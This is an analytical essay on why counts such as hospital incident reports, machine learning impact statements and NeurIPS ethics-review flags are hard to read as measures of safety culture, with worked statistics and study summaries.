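England has collected reports of patient safety incidents from its hospitals since 2003, including incidents that harmed nobody. *Trends in healthcare incident reporting and relationship to safety and quality data* (Hutchinson, Young and colleagues, 2009) analysed 18 months of these reports from every acute hospital in the country. Hospitals with higher reporting rates scored better on the safety culture questions in the national staff survey. Their reports also included a smaller proportion of slips, trips and falls, which suggests that staff at low-reporting hospitals were leaving out other kinds of incident. Reporting rates had no apparent relationship with death rates.

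Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015) returned to the question in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, using 5.9 million reports from 148 hospital trusts, the organisations that run England's public hospitals. They compared each trust's reporting rate in 2011 with its staff survey results and its death rate. With 148 trusts, a correlation has to be at least about 0.16 in either direction to be statistically significant.

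| Compared with the trust's reporting rate | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Staff say the trust encourages reporting | 0.26 |
| Staff say the trust tells them about incidents | 0.23 |
| Staff say they hear what changed after a report | 0.20 |
| Staff say the trust punishes people involved in incidents | −0.18 |
| Staff say they saw an incident in the last month | 0.09 |
| Death rate, adjusted for how ill the patients were | −0.01 |

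The reporting rate was more closely related to whether staff felt encouraged to report than to whether they had seen anything to report. But even the largest of these correlations is weak, accounting for only about 7% of the variation between trusts. It is also not very surprising that people report more where they say their employer wants them to, so this is evidence about a culture of reporting more than about safety culture in general.

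The lack of a link between reporting rates and death rates is hard to interpret, because most people who die in hospital die of their illness, and even a large difference in errors might barely change the number of deaths. Howell and colleagues conclude that nobody should use reporting rates to judge how safe a hospital is, although England's hospital regulator was doing so at the time. A hospital judged this way could easily move its rate in the direction the regulator preferred, by filing trivial reports or by discouraging staff from reporting.

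The trend over time is just as hard to interpret. Acute hospitals in England sent in about 67,000 reports between 2003 and 2005, and more than a million a year by 2013. The count rose because more hospitals had joined the system and their staff had got used to reporting, not because hospitals had become that much more dangerous.

### When the outcome doesn't depend on volunteers

Studies that use other measures of harm give a more familiar result. Researchers compared survey scores at 179 US hospitals with a combined rate of eight kinds of complication, taken from discharge records rather than staff reports. In nearly all of the 15 relationships they tested, better culture went with fewer complications, and seven of the 15 were statistically significant.

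*The association between patient safety culture and adverse events* (Vikan, Haugen and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 34 studies and found that 76% reported a link between better culture scores and less harm to patients. Some of these links are probably due to chance, since many of the studies made several comparisons. A 2013 review that pooled ten studies found no significant relationship.

A higher error count can accompany a better safety culture even when researchers read the charts themselves. In one study in the review, Camargo and colleagues (2012) examined 9,821 charts from 62 emergency care units. Units with better culture scores did not have significantly fewer preventable injuries, but they had more near misses that somebody had caught in time. A caught error may be more likely to be recorded in the chart than one nobody noticed, so a high count of near misses could mean that staff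 are alert.

### The arithmetic

The number of reports equals the number of errors multiplied by the share that staff report. A ward that makes 100 errors in a year and reports 20% of them files 20 reports, fewer than the 30 from a more open ward that makes 60 errors and reports half.

| | Quiet ward | Open ward |
|---|---|---|
| Errors made | 100 | 60 |
| Share reported | 20% | 50% |
| Reports | 20 | 30 |
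| Serious errors made | 10 | 6 |
| Serious errors reported, if staff in both wards report half | 5 | 3 |
| Serious errors as a share of all reports | 25% | 10% |

Anyone who saw only the number of reports would think the quiet ward was safer, although it makes two thirds more errors than the other ward. Report counts can also mislead about a single ward over time. If the quiet ward cuts its errors by a quarter and its staff start to report 40% of those that remain, its reports rise from 20 to 30 even though it has become safer.

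A count of error reports can be more misleading when the share of errors that staff report has more room to change. If staff already report 80% of errors, that share can rise by at most a quarter, so if reports double, there must have been more errors. If staff report only 1%, the share could double with hardly anyone noticing, and reports would then double even if the number of errors stayed the same.

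Hospitals are close to the low end of this range. *Sensitivity of routine system for reporting patient safety incidents in an NHS* (Sari, Sheldon and Cracknell, 2007) combined staff reports with a review of patients' notes at one large English hospital and found 324 incidents. Staff had reported 54 of them, or about one in six. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, a 2012 review by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), found that staff had reported 14% of the events that harmed older and disabled patients on Medicare. All 189 hospitals in that review had a reporting system, so having one did not distinguish any hospital from the others.

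The share of errors reported is far lower when researchers count every drug error, harmful or not. Westbrook, Li and colleagues audited 3,291 patient records at two Sydney hospitals for *What are incident reports telling us?* and found 12,567 prescribing errors, of which staff had reported about 1.2 in every thousand. The hospital with more incident reports had the lower rate of errors at audit, as the table above shows. More reports can therefore accompany fewer errors, but two hospitals are too few to show how common this is. *Paediatric medication incident reporting*, a later study by Li, Badgery-Parker and colleagues, found no difference in reporting rates between two children's hospitals.

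These audits also show that fear is only part of the reason for the missing reports. Of 539 prescribing errors in Sydney that were likely to cause harm, staff noticed 118 and reported seven, according to Macquarie University's *Study medication error reporting not indicative of patient safety*. So they noticed about 22% of the serious errors, and reported about 6% of those they noticed. Making people feel safe to speak should raise the second figure, but nobody can report an error they have not seen. (Staff may have noticed a few more without writing anything in the record.)

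### Telling more errors from more reporting

The severity of the reported errors helps somewhat. In the example, the quiet ward has fewer reports but more serious ones, because its staff mostly leave out minor errors. Counting only serious errors puts the two wards in the right order, as long as staff in both report the same share of them. That is plausible where serious errors are hard to hide, and Westbrook and colleagues found that staff reported potentially harmful errors about ten times as often as errors in general, though the share was still only 1.3%. However, the inspector general's later review found that US hospitals were no more likely to record severe harm than temporary harm, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. Nearly half of the events that hospitals missed went unrecorded because staff did not regard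 them as harm.

An independent audit of records is much better, because it estimates both the number of errors and the share that staff reported. Auditors miss some errors too, but the overlap between their findings and the staff's reports can be used to estimate how many. Sari and colleagues found 303 incidents in patients' notes, including 33 of the 54 that staff had reported, or 61%. If they also found 61% of the unreported incidents, there were about 500 in total, and staff had reported 11% of them. If reported incidents are more likely than others to appear in the notes, the true total is higher.

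Audits can also show whether harm is changing. HHS OIG's *Adverse Events in Hospitals* used record reviews to estimate that 27% of hospitalised Medicare patients suffered some harm in October 2008 and 25% in October 2018. That change is much smaller than the one in England's report counts over a similar period, and probably more believable. But audits take a lot of work. The Sydney researchers had to read thousands of records and watch 180 nurses give out drugs.

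It also helps to know what happened after each report. In the inspector general's later review, hospitals had captured 94 harm events, 48 of which had enough information to show what followed. The hospitals had investigated 17 of those 48, and 11 of the investigations led to some improvement. Collecting reports takes little effort, but investigating them takes skilled staff time, and changing a procedure may inconvenience everyone. The share of reports that lead to action is therefore harder to inflate than their number, although a manager could still inflate it by responding to each report with a pointless training session.

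### Confidential reporting in aviation

Aviation has gone further than most industries in making it safe to report a mistake. In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington hit a ridge in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly hit the same ridge after a similar misunderstanding. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines.

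The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), set up a reporting programme the next year, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. Since 1976, the space agency NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the FAA. NASA cannot punish pilots and does not have an airline's interests to protect.

A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic sends NASA a description of what went wrong, with their name and contact details on a separate strip. An analyst may call to ask questions. NASA then returns the strip, stamped with the date, and removes identifying details from the report before adding it to a public database. The FAA may not use these reports to punish anyone, unless they concern accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation another way, it generally waives the penalty for someone who filed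 a report within ten days, provided the violation was not deliberate and the person had a clean record for the previous five years. This gives pilots a selfish reason to report their honest mistakes.

The system is good at finding hazards, such as a confusing chart or two airports with similar lights. It doesn't measure how often these hazards occur, because nobody knows what share of incidents people report. The number of reports on a problem is at best a minimum. The waiver probably also skews the reports, since a pilot gains most from reporting a violation that a controller may have seen on radar.

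It can't measure the safety culture of a particular airline either, because NASA removes the airline's name along with the pilot's. This anonymity makes people willing to report, but an organisation that also wants to compare employers would need a second source, such as an audit.

### The same ambiguity in machine learning

Several counts in machine learning have this problem. If reviewers at a conference such as NeurIPS send more papers to ethics review, the papers may have become more troubling or the reviewers more attentive. If an AI company discloses more incidents, it may be having more of them, looking harder, or hiding less. Even legal duties don't guarantee disclosure. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that US hospitals reported only five of 15 events that the rules required them to report externally.

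The number of safety concerns that staff raise inside a company is also ambiguous. A count of zero is probably the hardest to interpret, because the company may have nothing to worry about or its staff may have learned to keep quiet.

Conferences could audit their flags with fairly little effort by asking a second group of reviewers to read a random sample of unflagged papers. An auditor checking incidents and staff concerns would need a company's internal logs and messages, which outsiders seldom see.

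## Impact statements in research papers

Outsiders can't see a company's internal logs, but they can read the papers its researchers publish. Many machine learning papers now contain an impact statement, a short passage on the possible social consequences of the work. Anyone can download thousands of these statements and use them to gauge how seriously researchers take risk, but this works only if researchers who write about risk also handle it differently from those who don't.

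### The NeurIPS requirement of 2020

NeurIPS, one of the world's largest AI conferences, began requiring impact statements in 2020. Authors had to discuss the possible good and bad consequences of their work in a section that did not count towards the page limit. If their work was very theoretical, they could write that the discussion was not applicable. Reviewers checked whether the statement was adequate, but the conference would not reject a paper for its statement alone.

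*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The statements averaged 169 words, or about seven sentences. About 10% of papers opted out, some with only "Not applicable". The opt-out rate and the length both depended heavily on the paper's subject.

| Subject area | Papers that opted out | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|
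| Theory | 25% | 117 |
| Optimization | 24% | 118 |
| Applications | 2% | 203 |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 1% | 211 |
| All papers | 10% | 169 |

The opt-out count is fairly reliable. Ashurst and colleagues treated every statement of more than 60 words as a real attempt, read the 361 shorter ones themselves, and found 74 of those ambiguous. Depending on how the ambiguous statements are classified, the opt-out rate could range from 7% to 11%.

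The length of an impact statement is a poor guide to its authors' attitudes. Statements averaged 182 words in papers whose authors all worked in the United States, against 135 in papers from China. NeurIPS papers have to be in English, so differences in length between countries would partly reflect how easily people write English. The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on the language model GPT-3. Some of that paper's authors had worked mainly on analysing its ethical issues, so in that case the length did reflect staff time spent on the subject.

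The statements also used more positive language than negative. On average, they contained 4.6 synonyms of "positive" and 3.6 of "negative", and about twice as many synonyms of "strength" as of "limitation". Word counts are a crude measure, because an author can imply a benefit without using a positive word, for example by mentioning hospitals. But Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), who read a sample of 300 statements, also found that some authors left out negative consequences or wrote that there were none. The most common topics in their sample were bias (24%), robustness and reliability (21%) and privacy (19%). Only 6% of the statements discussed effects on jobs.

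For *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (2020), Abuhamad and Rheault surveyed 50 researchers, about three quarters of whom had submitted a paper to NeurIPS that year. The vast majority had spent less than two hours on the impact statement. More than 75% of those who submitted believed reviewers had ignored it, and almost 90% thought it was unclear how reviewers would assess it. One respondent predicted the statements would become "pro forma", since authors could look at previous years' papers for "inspiration". The survey was small and open to anyone who saw the link, so the percentages are rough. People with strong feelings about the requirement were probably more likely to answer.

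### When the statement became optional

In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the compulsory section with a checklist. Authors had to answer whether they had discussed negative impacts, but no longer had to write a separate statement. Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022), in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, searched the accepted 2021 papers for phrases such as "societal impact" and found a statement in 32.9% of them.

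The year before, 90% of papers had contained more than an opt-out. The rule change probably caused most of the fall, since the research community can't have changed very much in a year. Discussion of impacts also now counted towards the page limit, although NeurIPS added a page to make room for it and other new material. The true fall may be somewhat smaller than measured, because Liu and colleagues' program may have missed some statements. They read only 12 of the 1,566 papers in which it had found none. Those 12 contained no statements, but the program could still have missed statements in as many as a fifth of the rest.

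Liu and colleagues then read 231 of the statements closely. NeurIPS had asked authors to focus on negative impacts, but 36% of the statements discussed positive ones. Many authors treated the problem as outside their control. Malicious users appeared in 14% of statements, and other authors left practitioners, their subfield or future work to address any harm. Authors proposed a way to reduce a harm in 11% of statements and had carried one out in five (2.2%).

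The last figure comes closest to measuring conduct, but it may still be too high. One of the five named the environmental harm of training large models and offered as a remedy an algorithm that needed less computing power. Machine learning researchers want faster algorithms anyway, so the authors may well have built it without considering the environment.

The checklist is even easier to satisfy than the statement. Its current question is whether the paper discusses both positive and negative societal impacts. *Algorithm- and Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds for Diffusion Models* (2025) answered "Yes", then explained that the work was mostly theoretical and raised no societal or ethical concern. That may be true, but a count of "Yes" answers would not distinguish this paper from one whose authors had spent a month looking for ways to misuse their system. *Ethics Statements in AI Music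 Papers* (2025) criticizes the checklist for being long and tedious, not reaching the paper's readers, and leading researchers to see ethics as bureaucracy.

### A sentence ready to paste

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) moved in roughly the opposite direction. Its 2023 guidelines followed the NeurIPS checklist, but it then introduced a compulsory impact statement. Authors without much to say could copy a text that ICML supplied, which describes the paper as work to advance machine learning, with many potential societal consequences, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". Jessica Hullman (2024), in *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement*, found this slightly amusing, since it is about what she would expect authors to be thinking without any requirement. ICML did warn authors to consider whether they had more to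 say, because the statement would be visible if a reviewer later flagged the paper for ethics review.

There appears to be no published count of how many papers use ICML's wording for their impact statements, but making one would be fairly easy. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026), a study of peer review, drew on 3,256 accepted papers from ICML 2025, all of them public. A program could extract the impact statement from each paper, remove line breaks and hyphens, and compare the result with ICML's wording. It would need to separate statements that copy the wording exactly, change a few words, add something specific, or are original. Someone should then read a couple of hundred at random to check the sorting. The count would cover only accepted papers, since ICML did not publish the rest.

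A similar search has already worked on disclosures of AI use. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) examined 12,577 such passages from submissions to ICLR, another large conference, and found one repeated word for word in 95 unrelated submissions. That passage included all the details readers expect, but it can hardly have described 95 different projects accurately.

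The ICML count should separate papers by subject. The ready-made text may be the most honest thing an author could write in a paper that proves a theorem about optimization, but in a paper on voice cloning it would suggest that the authors had not thought about fraud or preferred not to mention it.

### Why full compliance tells us so little

If nearly every paper includes an impact statement, an observer can't use its presence to tell careful authors from careless ones. Suppose that 30% of authors think seriously about the risks of their work. This figure and the others in this table are invented, but they illustrate how much an observer could learn from one paper.

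| What the observer sees | Careful authors who do this | Other authors who do this | Chance that this author is careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| A statement, where the conference requires one | 99% | 98% | 30% |
| A statement, where it is optional | 60% | 20% | 56% |
| A change to the project to reduce a harm | 10% | 1% | 81% |

A compulsory statement barely changes the observer's estimate. An optional statement is more informative because careless authors often skip it. With these numbers, 32% of papers would have an optional statement, which is close to the actual figure for NeurIPS in 2021, though many other combinations of numbers would give the same total. A change to the project is rare, but it is the best evidence in the table because few people would make one without a reason.

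A conference that makes impact statements compulsory gets more of them and learns less from each. The requirement may still serve the conference's other aims, but the compliance rate can't be used as an indicator of safety culture.

Even when every paper includes an impact statement, the content can vary. ICML's ready-made text helps measure this variation because uninterested authors can simply paste it in, and a program can count those who do. Ashurst and colleagues, by contrast, had to interpret dozens of vague short statements. For a while, an author who wrote something specific instead of pasting the two sentences was probably showing at least a little interest.

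### Harder questions

Hullman, who also worked on the studies of NeurIPS statements, describes many of them as "fairly vacuous", with buzzwords such as privacy but little engagement with existing research. She suggests that authors discuss impacts in the related work section and cite researchers who have studied the harms. Authors already know how to review literature, and reviewers can spot missing references. A reader of her post objected that authors would cite any critical paper they could find just before the deadline, and that the same few citations would spread from paper to paper. This seems likely to happen to some extent, although a bad citation is easier to check than a vague worry.

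*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) proposes something more demanding, a sheet of 15 questions about existential risk for researchers to fill in when they write safety papers. Existential risks are those that could permanently curtail humanity's potential. Some questions are about how the work reduces these risks and in what future scenario it could prevent a large loss of life. Others are about weaknesses, such as whether the results depend on strong theoretical assumptions, or whether competitive companies would avoid the method because it makes a system less useful.

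Six of the questions are about the balance between safety and general capabilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika note that a more capable model often scores better on safety tests too. A new method that raises a safety score only by making the model more capable may do no more for safety than ordinary progress would. They therefore ask authors how their work might speed up general capabilities or bring a catastrophe closer. They also recommend measuring a method's effect on both a safety score and a standard test of ability, such as accuracy at recognising images.

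This is better than asking for "broader impact" because another researcher can repeat both measurements, and authors who answer honestly may have to admit something unflattering. Hendrycks and Mazeika, for example, filled in a sheet for a well-known method of training image classifiers to resist deliberately altered pictures. They ticked the box for competitive pressure because the method made the classifiers less accurate on normal pictures and considerably more expensive to train.

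However, it was easy for them to be frank because other people wrote the paper. Researchers whose careers depend on a result would have more reason to tick the flattering boxes. The same sheet lists safety culture among the things the paper improves, because it created a metric. Researchers could make a similar claim about almost any safety paper, and it would be hard to disprove. The sheet is also deliberately narrow, so a researcher could complete it conscientiously without considering discrimination or privacy.

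### Fluent text at almost no cost

All these proposals assume that writing a plausible answer takes some effort. In 2020 most authors in Abuhamad and Rheault's survey spent up to two hours on their impact statement. A language model can now draft a statement, or answers to all 15 questions on a risk sheet, in less time than it takes to read the paper's abstract.

The best evidence on how far authors rely on such drafts comes from the NeurIPS track for position papers, which argue for a view. For 2026, the organisers required authors to write these papers substantially themselves, using AI only for copy-editing and similar small changes. They then checked the submissions with Pangram, a commercial detector. NeurIPS (2026) reported that Pangram gave 273 of the 969 submissions (28.2%) its maximum score, up from 8.2% the year before. The organisers rejected 178 papers without review and asked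 for proof that another 123 had followed the rule.

A paper can get the maximum score even if AI didn't write every word. The detector divides a paper into windows of about 250 to 350 words and marks each one as AI-generated or not, so one generated paragraph can affect how the paragraphs around it are marked. When the organisers used windows of about 100 words, only 2.2% of submissions got the maximum, and 12.7% scored at least 90%. But smaller windows also miss more AI-generated text. Of ten papers that ChatGPT had written, all got the maximum with the normal windows and none did with the 100-word ones.

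False alarms seem to be less of a problem. Audits had put the detector's false-alarm rate at under 0.1%, which would mean about one paper in a group this size, and it gave no high scores to 159 papers from a 2022 conference held before ChatGPT existed. The organisers also tested it on light and heavy editing of ten human-written passages, and it flagged none of the permitted uses. That test was small, though, and *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), which used Pangram on ICML reviews, calls the detector's classifications imperfect estimates.

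The screening covered whole papers, not impact statements. But if many authors let AI write the argument of a position paper against an explicit rule, they probably don't take more trouble over a compulsory section that they think nobody reads. A signed declaration wasn't enough to establish how people had worked, because in 22 of the rejected papers at least half of the text looked AI-generated although the authors had denied using AI or failed to declare it.

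Running the detector on impact statements would not solve the problem. The average statement from 2020 is shorter than the detector's normal window. More importantly, the detector estimates whether a person or a model wrote the text, not whether anyone thought about it. A researcher with poor English may have worried about misuse for weeks and then asked a model to write the statement, while a careless researcher can type a platitude by hand.

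Language models also make it harder to follow changes in wording over time. Qiu, Chen and Li (2025), in *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style*, measured how boldly authors describe their results. For each of 8,485 papers submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2025, they had a language model write 30 new abstracts based on the same methods and results, in the styles of characters ranging from cautious to visionary. A second model judged whether the real abstract made stronger claims than each of the new ones.

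Qiu and colleagues turned these judgements into scores using the Bradley–Terry model, which can also rank chess players. Each style has a strength, and the chance that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of both strengths. A style with a strength of 3 would beat one with a strength of 1 three times out of four. Because every comparison uses the same results, a paper doesn't get a high score just for having impressive findings. The scores were also reliable. When the researchers randomly split the 30 characters into two groups of 15 and scored the papers with each group, the two rankings had an average correlation of 0.89.

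Rhetorical strength in abstracts rose sharply after 2023, and the papers with the boldest abstracts also showed the most signs of AI writing. Qiu and colleagues conclude that writing assistance largely drove the increase. The correlation may exist because researchers who like bold claims also like using AI, but the timing fits their conclusion. The study covers abstracts, but impact statements are presumably at least as easy to delegate to a model. If statements from 2026 are longer and mention more kinds of harm than those from 2020, better AI writing tools may be the reason.

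### Statements as a prompt to think

The usual defence of impact statements is that they were designed to make researchers think, not to measure anything. In *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021) hoped that researchers would notice risks earlier, look for ways to reduce them, and perhaps change the direction of their work. Over time, the habit might produce a generation of researchers who consider risks when choosing projects. Mediocre statements would not refute this defence, because writing them could still be useful practice.

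Some evidence supports this. In 2020, three quarters of theory papers included a real statement even though NeurIPS had told their authors they could skip it. Some of the researchers in Abuhamad and Rheault's survey found the thinking the most valuable part.

Prunkl and colleagues were not confident that the requirement would work, however. They warned that statements could trivialise ethics or give people a false sense of security. They also noted that authors write them after finishing the project. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* suggests collecting statements a week before the paper is due, which might improve the writing but would seldom leave time to redo an experiment.

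Asking researchers about risks early doesn't guarantee thorough answers either. Prunkl and colleagues describe a British research funder that asked nanoscientists to list their projects' risks when they applied for money. Most listed minor ones, such as laboratory safety, and none mentioned future effects on society. The applicants said they had felt unqualified for the task. Those who went further had brought in specialists from other fields.

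If impact statements are meant to prompt reflection, we can judge them by whether projects change. One method is to compare versions of the same paper. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte et al., 2026) did this for 446 papers that authors had revised after an ethics flag, and found a relevant change to the methods or procedures in only 17%. The same kind of comparison could show whether authors who named a privacy risk in their statement later removed names from their data or restricted access to it. It would not show that writing the statement caused these changes, because authors already worried about privacy would be more likely both to name the risk and to act on it.

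An experiment could separate the two. The reader who criticised Hullman's proposal also suggested letting a random half of NeurIPS papers omit the statement, then checking a year later whether their impacts seemed any worse. That outcome would be very hard to judge, and a statement written at submission comes too late to affect the paper. A better experiment would randomly assign some research groups to write a statement at the start of a project. People who didn't know which groups had written one could then look for specific changes, such as an extra safety test, a restricted release or an abandoned experiment.

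Such an experiment would have to be large, but not impossibly so. If 5% of projects would include such a change anyway, and writing a statement raised the share to 8%, the organisers would need about 1,060 projects in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. NeurIPS received more than 9,000 submissions in 2020, and ICML has already assigned reviewers at random to different rules on AI use. The organisers would also need to register every project at the start, because a researcher who drops a dangerous idea after thinking it through may never publish a paper about it.

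## Ethics review flags at NeurIPS

Conference reviewers use ethics flags to send papers to a separate ethics review. Flags have an advantage over impact statements, which authors write about their own work, because authors can't give themselves a good result. But the number of flags depends on how closely reviewers look as well as on what the papers contain, much as with hospital error reports.

NeurIPS has had ethics review since 2020. In 2023, the people who ran it interpreted a drop in the share of flagged papers as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously, but the published figures provide little support for that conclusion.

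### From flag to decision

Each NeurIPS paper goes to several reviewers, chosen mainly for their technical knowledge, and to an area chair who oversees them. Under the current handbook (NeurIPS, 2026), any of them may flag a paper for a possible violation of the conference's code of ethics. Ethics reviewers then comment, the authors can reply, and the original reviewers and area chair consider the comments when they deliberate. Ethics reviewers can't reject a paper, but the program chairs, who run reviewing for the whole conference, can do so on ethical grounds in extreme cases.

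According to NeurIPS's *2024 Ethics Reviewers Guidelines* (2024), a flag is a claim that an ethical concern exists, which the ethics reviewer must then validate or disprove. The number of flags therefore measures how many claims were raised, before anyone has checked them.

Liu and colleagues point out that ethics reviews in 2021 also came late, after authors had already seen their scores. NeurIPS checked whether authors had followed the recommendations only if it had made acceptance conditional on them. Liu and colleagues read all 96 public ethics reviews from that year, which covered 50 papers. About half recommended that the authors identify or discuss a problem, and 27% recommended steps to reduce it. Two thirds suggested adding material, while only 6% suggested removing something, such as an experiment that predicted whether people were attractive.

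### The published figures

NeurIPS has a main track and, since 2021, a separate track for papers on datasets and benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems). The 2022 figures in this table come from the 2023 report.

| Year | Main-track papers flagged | Share of main track | Share of both tracks | Published outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Unknown; 13 forwarded to ethics reviewers | Unknown | Unknown | 4 rejections, 7 conditional acceptances |
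| 2021 | 265 of 9,122 | 2.9% | Unknown | Main track: 1 rejection, 8 conditional acceptances |
| 2022 | 362 of 10,411 | 3.5% | 4.37% | Datasets track only |
| 2023 | 395 of 12,345 | 3.2% | 3.77% | None |
| 2024–2026 | None published | None published | None published | None |

The 2020 count of 13 papers is not comparable with the later counts, because only flagged papers with strong technical reviews went to the pool of 22 ethics reviewers that year, according to *The Ethics Board* (2021), a Computational Complexity blog post that quotes the 2020 program chairs. The chairs said they rejected four of the 13 "because of ethical considerations". Liu and colleagues write that NeurIPS could not reject a paper solely on ethical grounds that year, so ethics may have been one reason among several.

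In 2021 every flagged paper was eligible for ethics review, however weak it was technically. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that 250 of the flagged papers received at least one ethics review. The program chairs made acceptance of eight papers conditional on changes, and eventually accepted all eight. They rejected one main-track paper on ethical grounds, because its authors could not realistically have made the necessary changes before the final version was due. The datasets track, which joined the process late, had ten flagged papers and rejected one partly for ethical reasons.

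NeurIPS does not appear to have published a count of ethics flags for 2024, 2025 or 2026. Chen and Lakkaraju (2024), who chaired ethics review in 2024, described the process when recruiting reviewers but gave no figures. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) gives the number of main-track submissions, 21,575, and the number of papers rejected because a co-author had reviewed negligently, but doesn't mention ethics flags. At the 2023 rate, there would have been about 690 flags.

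Outsiders can't reconstruct the count either. In its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) says that it does not publicly label flagged papers and that it lets authors decide whether to publish the ethics reviews of their accepted papers. Outsiders could see more of the process in 2021, when the ethics reviews of all accepted papers were public.

### Would a second committee flag the same papers?

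In 2021 NeurIPS sent a random tenth of its submissions to two independent committees that didn't know about each other. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues compared the results for the 882 papers still under consideration when authors received their first reviews, in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (2023).

| | Second committee flagged | Second committee did not flag | Total |
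|---|---|---|---|
| First committee flagged | 3 | 20 | 23 |
| First committee did not flag | 19 | 840 | 859 |
| Total | 22 | 860 | 882 |

The committees agreed on 3 + 840 = 843 papers, or 95.6%. This sounds excellent, but flags are so rare that two committees flagging papers at random would agree almost as often. Cohen's kappa is a standard measure of agreement that allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

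It is 1 if two judges always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than chance would produce. To find the chance agreement, we use how often each committee flagged papers:

- The first committee flagged 23 of 882 papers (2.61%) and the second flagged 22 (2.49%).
- If they had chosen independently, both would have flagged 2.61% × 2.49% = 0.07% of papers.
- Neither would have flagged 97.39% × 97.51% = 94.96%.
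- Chance agreement is the sum of these two figures, 95.03%.

Kappa is therefore (0.9558 − 0.9503) / (1 − 0.9503) = 0.0055 / 0.0497, or about 0.11. The committees achieved only about a ninth of the agreement that was possible beyond chance. Kappa was higher, at about 0.34, for acceptance decisions, which researchers already complain are too random. The committees disagreed on 23.0% of those decisions, and random decisions would have produced disagreement on 35.1%.

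The flags were not purely random, though. Random flagging would have given the two committees an average of 0.6 flagged papers in common, and three or more only about 2% of the time. The kappa estimate is also rough because it depends on so few papers. It would have been about 0.02 if the committees had shared one flagged paper and about 0.25 if they had shared six.

The two totals, 23 and 22, were almost identical. Low reliability is therefore a serious problem for judging a paper or a laboratory by its flags, but less of a problem for measuring the rate across a whole conference, where random differences in who reviews which paper mostly average out. A general change in how reviewers use the flag would still affect the conference-wide rate.

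### False alarms and missed papers

The ethics reviewers often disagreed too. In 2021, 202 flagged papers received two ethics reviews. For 61% of these papers, at least one reviewer ticked a box to indicate no ethical issue, and in 42% of those cases the other reviewer disagreed. Both reviewers therefore ticked the box for about 35% of the papers, only one did for 26%, and neither did for 39%. This gives a kappa of about 0.49, much higher than the 0.11 for flagging, although the two figures come from different tasks and different sets of papers.

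In answer to another question, at least one ethics reviewer indicated for 82% of the same papers that the authors had not acknowledged the issue. Both reviewers had seen no issue in 35% of the papers, so the two groups must overlap by at least 17% of the total. In those papers, a reviewer apparently faulted the authors for not acknowledging an issue that neither reviewer thought existed, and the form may have caused the confusion.

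Some of the false alarms had little to do with ethics. Bengio and colleagues mention that some reviewers flagged papers for poorly presented results and others for plagiarism, which the form listed by mistake. These flags may help explain why NeurIPS accepted only 16% of flagged papers, compared with 25.6% of all submissions, so the lower rate doesn't show that ethical concerns caused the rejections.

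*Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) reports that reviewers flagged 419 main-track papers but named no specific area of concern for 115 of them. A manual check of those 115 found no apparent ethical issue in 103. So at least 103 of the 419 main-track flags, about a quarter, were false alarms, and probably more, since the report doesn't give the number among the other 304. In the datasets track, 50 of the 81 flagged papers had no apparent issue. Of the remaining 31, two had minor issues, 25 had serious ones, and four had issues bad enough for the ethics chairs to recommend rejection or conditional acceptance.

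In both years the organisers searched submissions for terms such as "surveillance" and found papers with ethical problems that reviewers had not flagged. In 2021 they also found papers that used retired datasets.

The overlap between the two committees' flags gives a very rough estimate of how many problematic papers reviewers missed. If every flag was justified and every problematic paper was equally likely to be flagged, each committee found about 13% of the problematic papers, and about 169 of the 882 papers were problematic. That estimate is probably too high, because false alarms add to each committee's total without adding much to the overlap. If half the flags were false alarms but the three shared ones were sound, the estimate falls to about 42 papers, and each committee would still have missed roughly three quarters of them.

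### Did the falling rate show progress?

The number of flagged papers rose from 474 in 2022 to 502 in 2023, but submissions grew faster, so the share of submissions flagged fell from 4.37% to 3.77%. The ethics chairs, writing in NeurIPS (2023), were especially pleased that the datasets track had fewer flagged papers even though its submissions had more than doubled. They believed these trends meant the research community was taking ethics "more seriously".

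The lower flag rate in 2023 may mean that researchers were taking ethics more seriously than in 2022. Authors had had several years of checklists and guidelines by then, and some may have avoided problems or documented their data better. But this assumes that reviewers flagged papers as readily in both years. If they were busier or less interested in 2023, the rate would have fallen even if the papers had not improved. The same reasoning would imply that researchers took ethics less seriously in 2022 than in 2021, because the main track's rate rose between those years, yet the 2022 chairs wrote of growing interest in ethical reflection.

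The chairs' point about the datasets track depends on which count of the 2022 flags is right, because the two yearly reports disagree.

| Track | 2022 flags, according to the 2022 report | 2022 flags, according to the 2023 report | 2023 flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 419 (4.0%) | 362 (3.5%) | 395 (3.2%) |
| Datasets and benchmarks | 81 (18.1%) | 112 (25.1%) | 107 (11.0%) |
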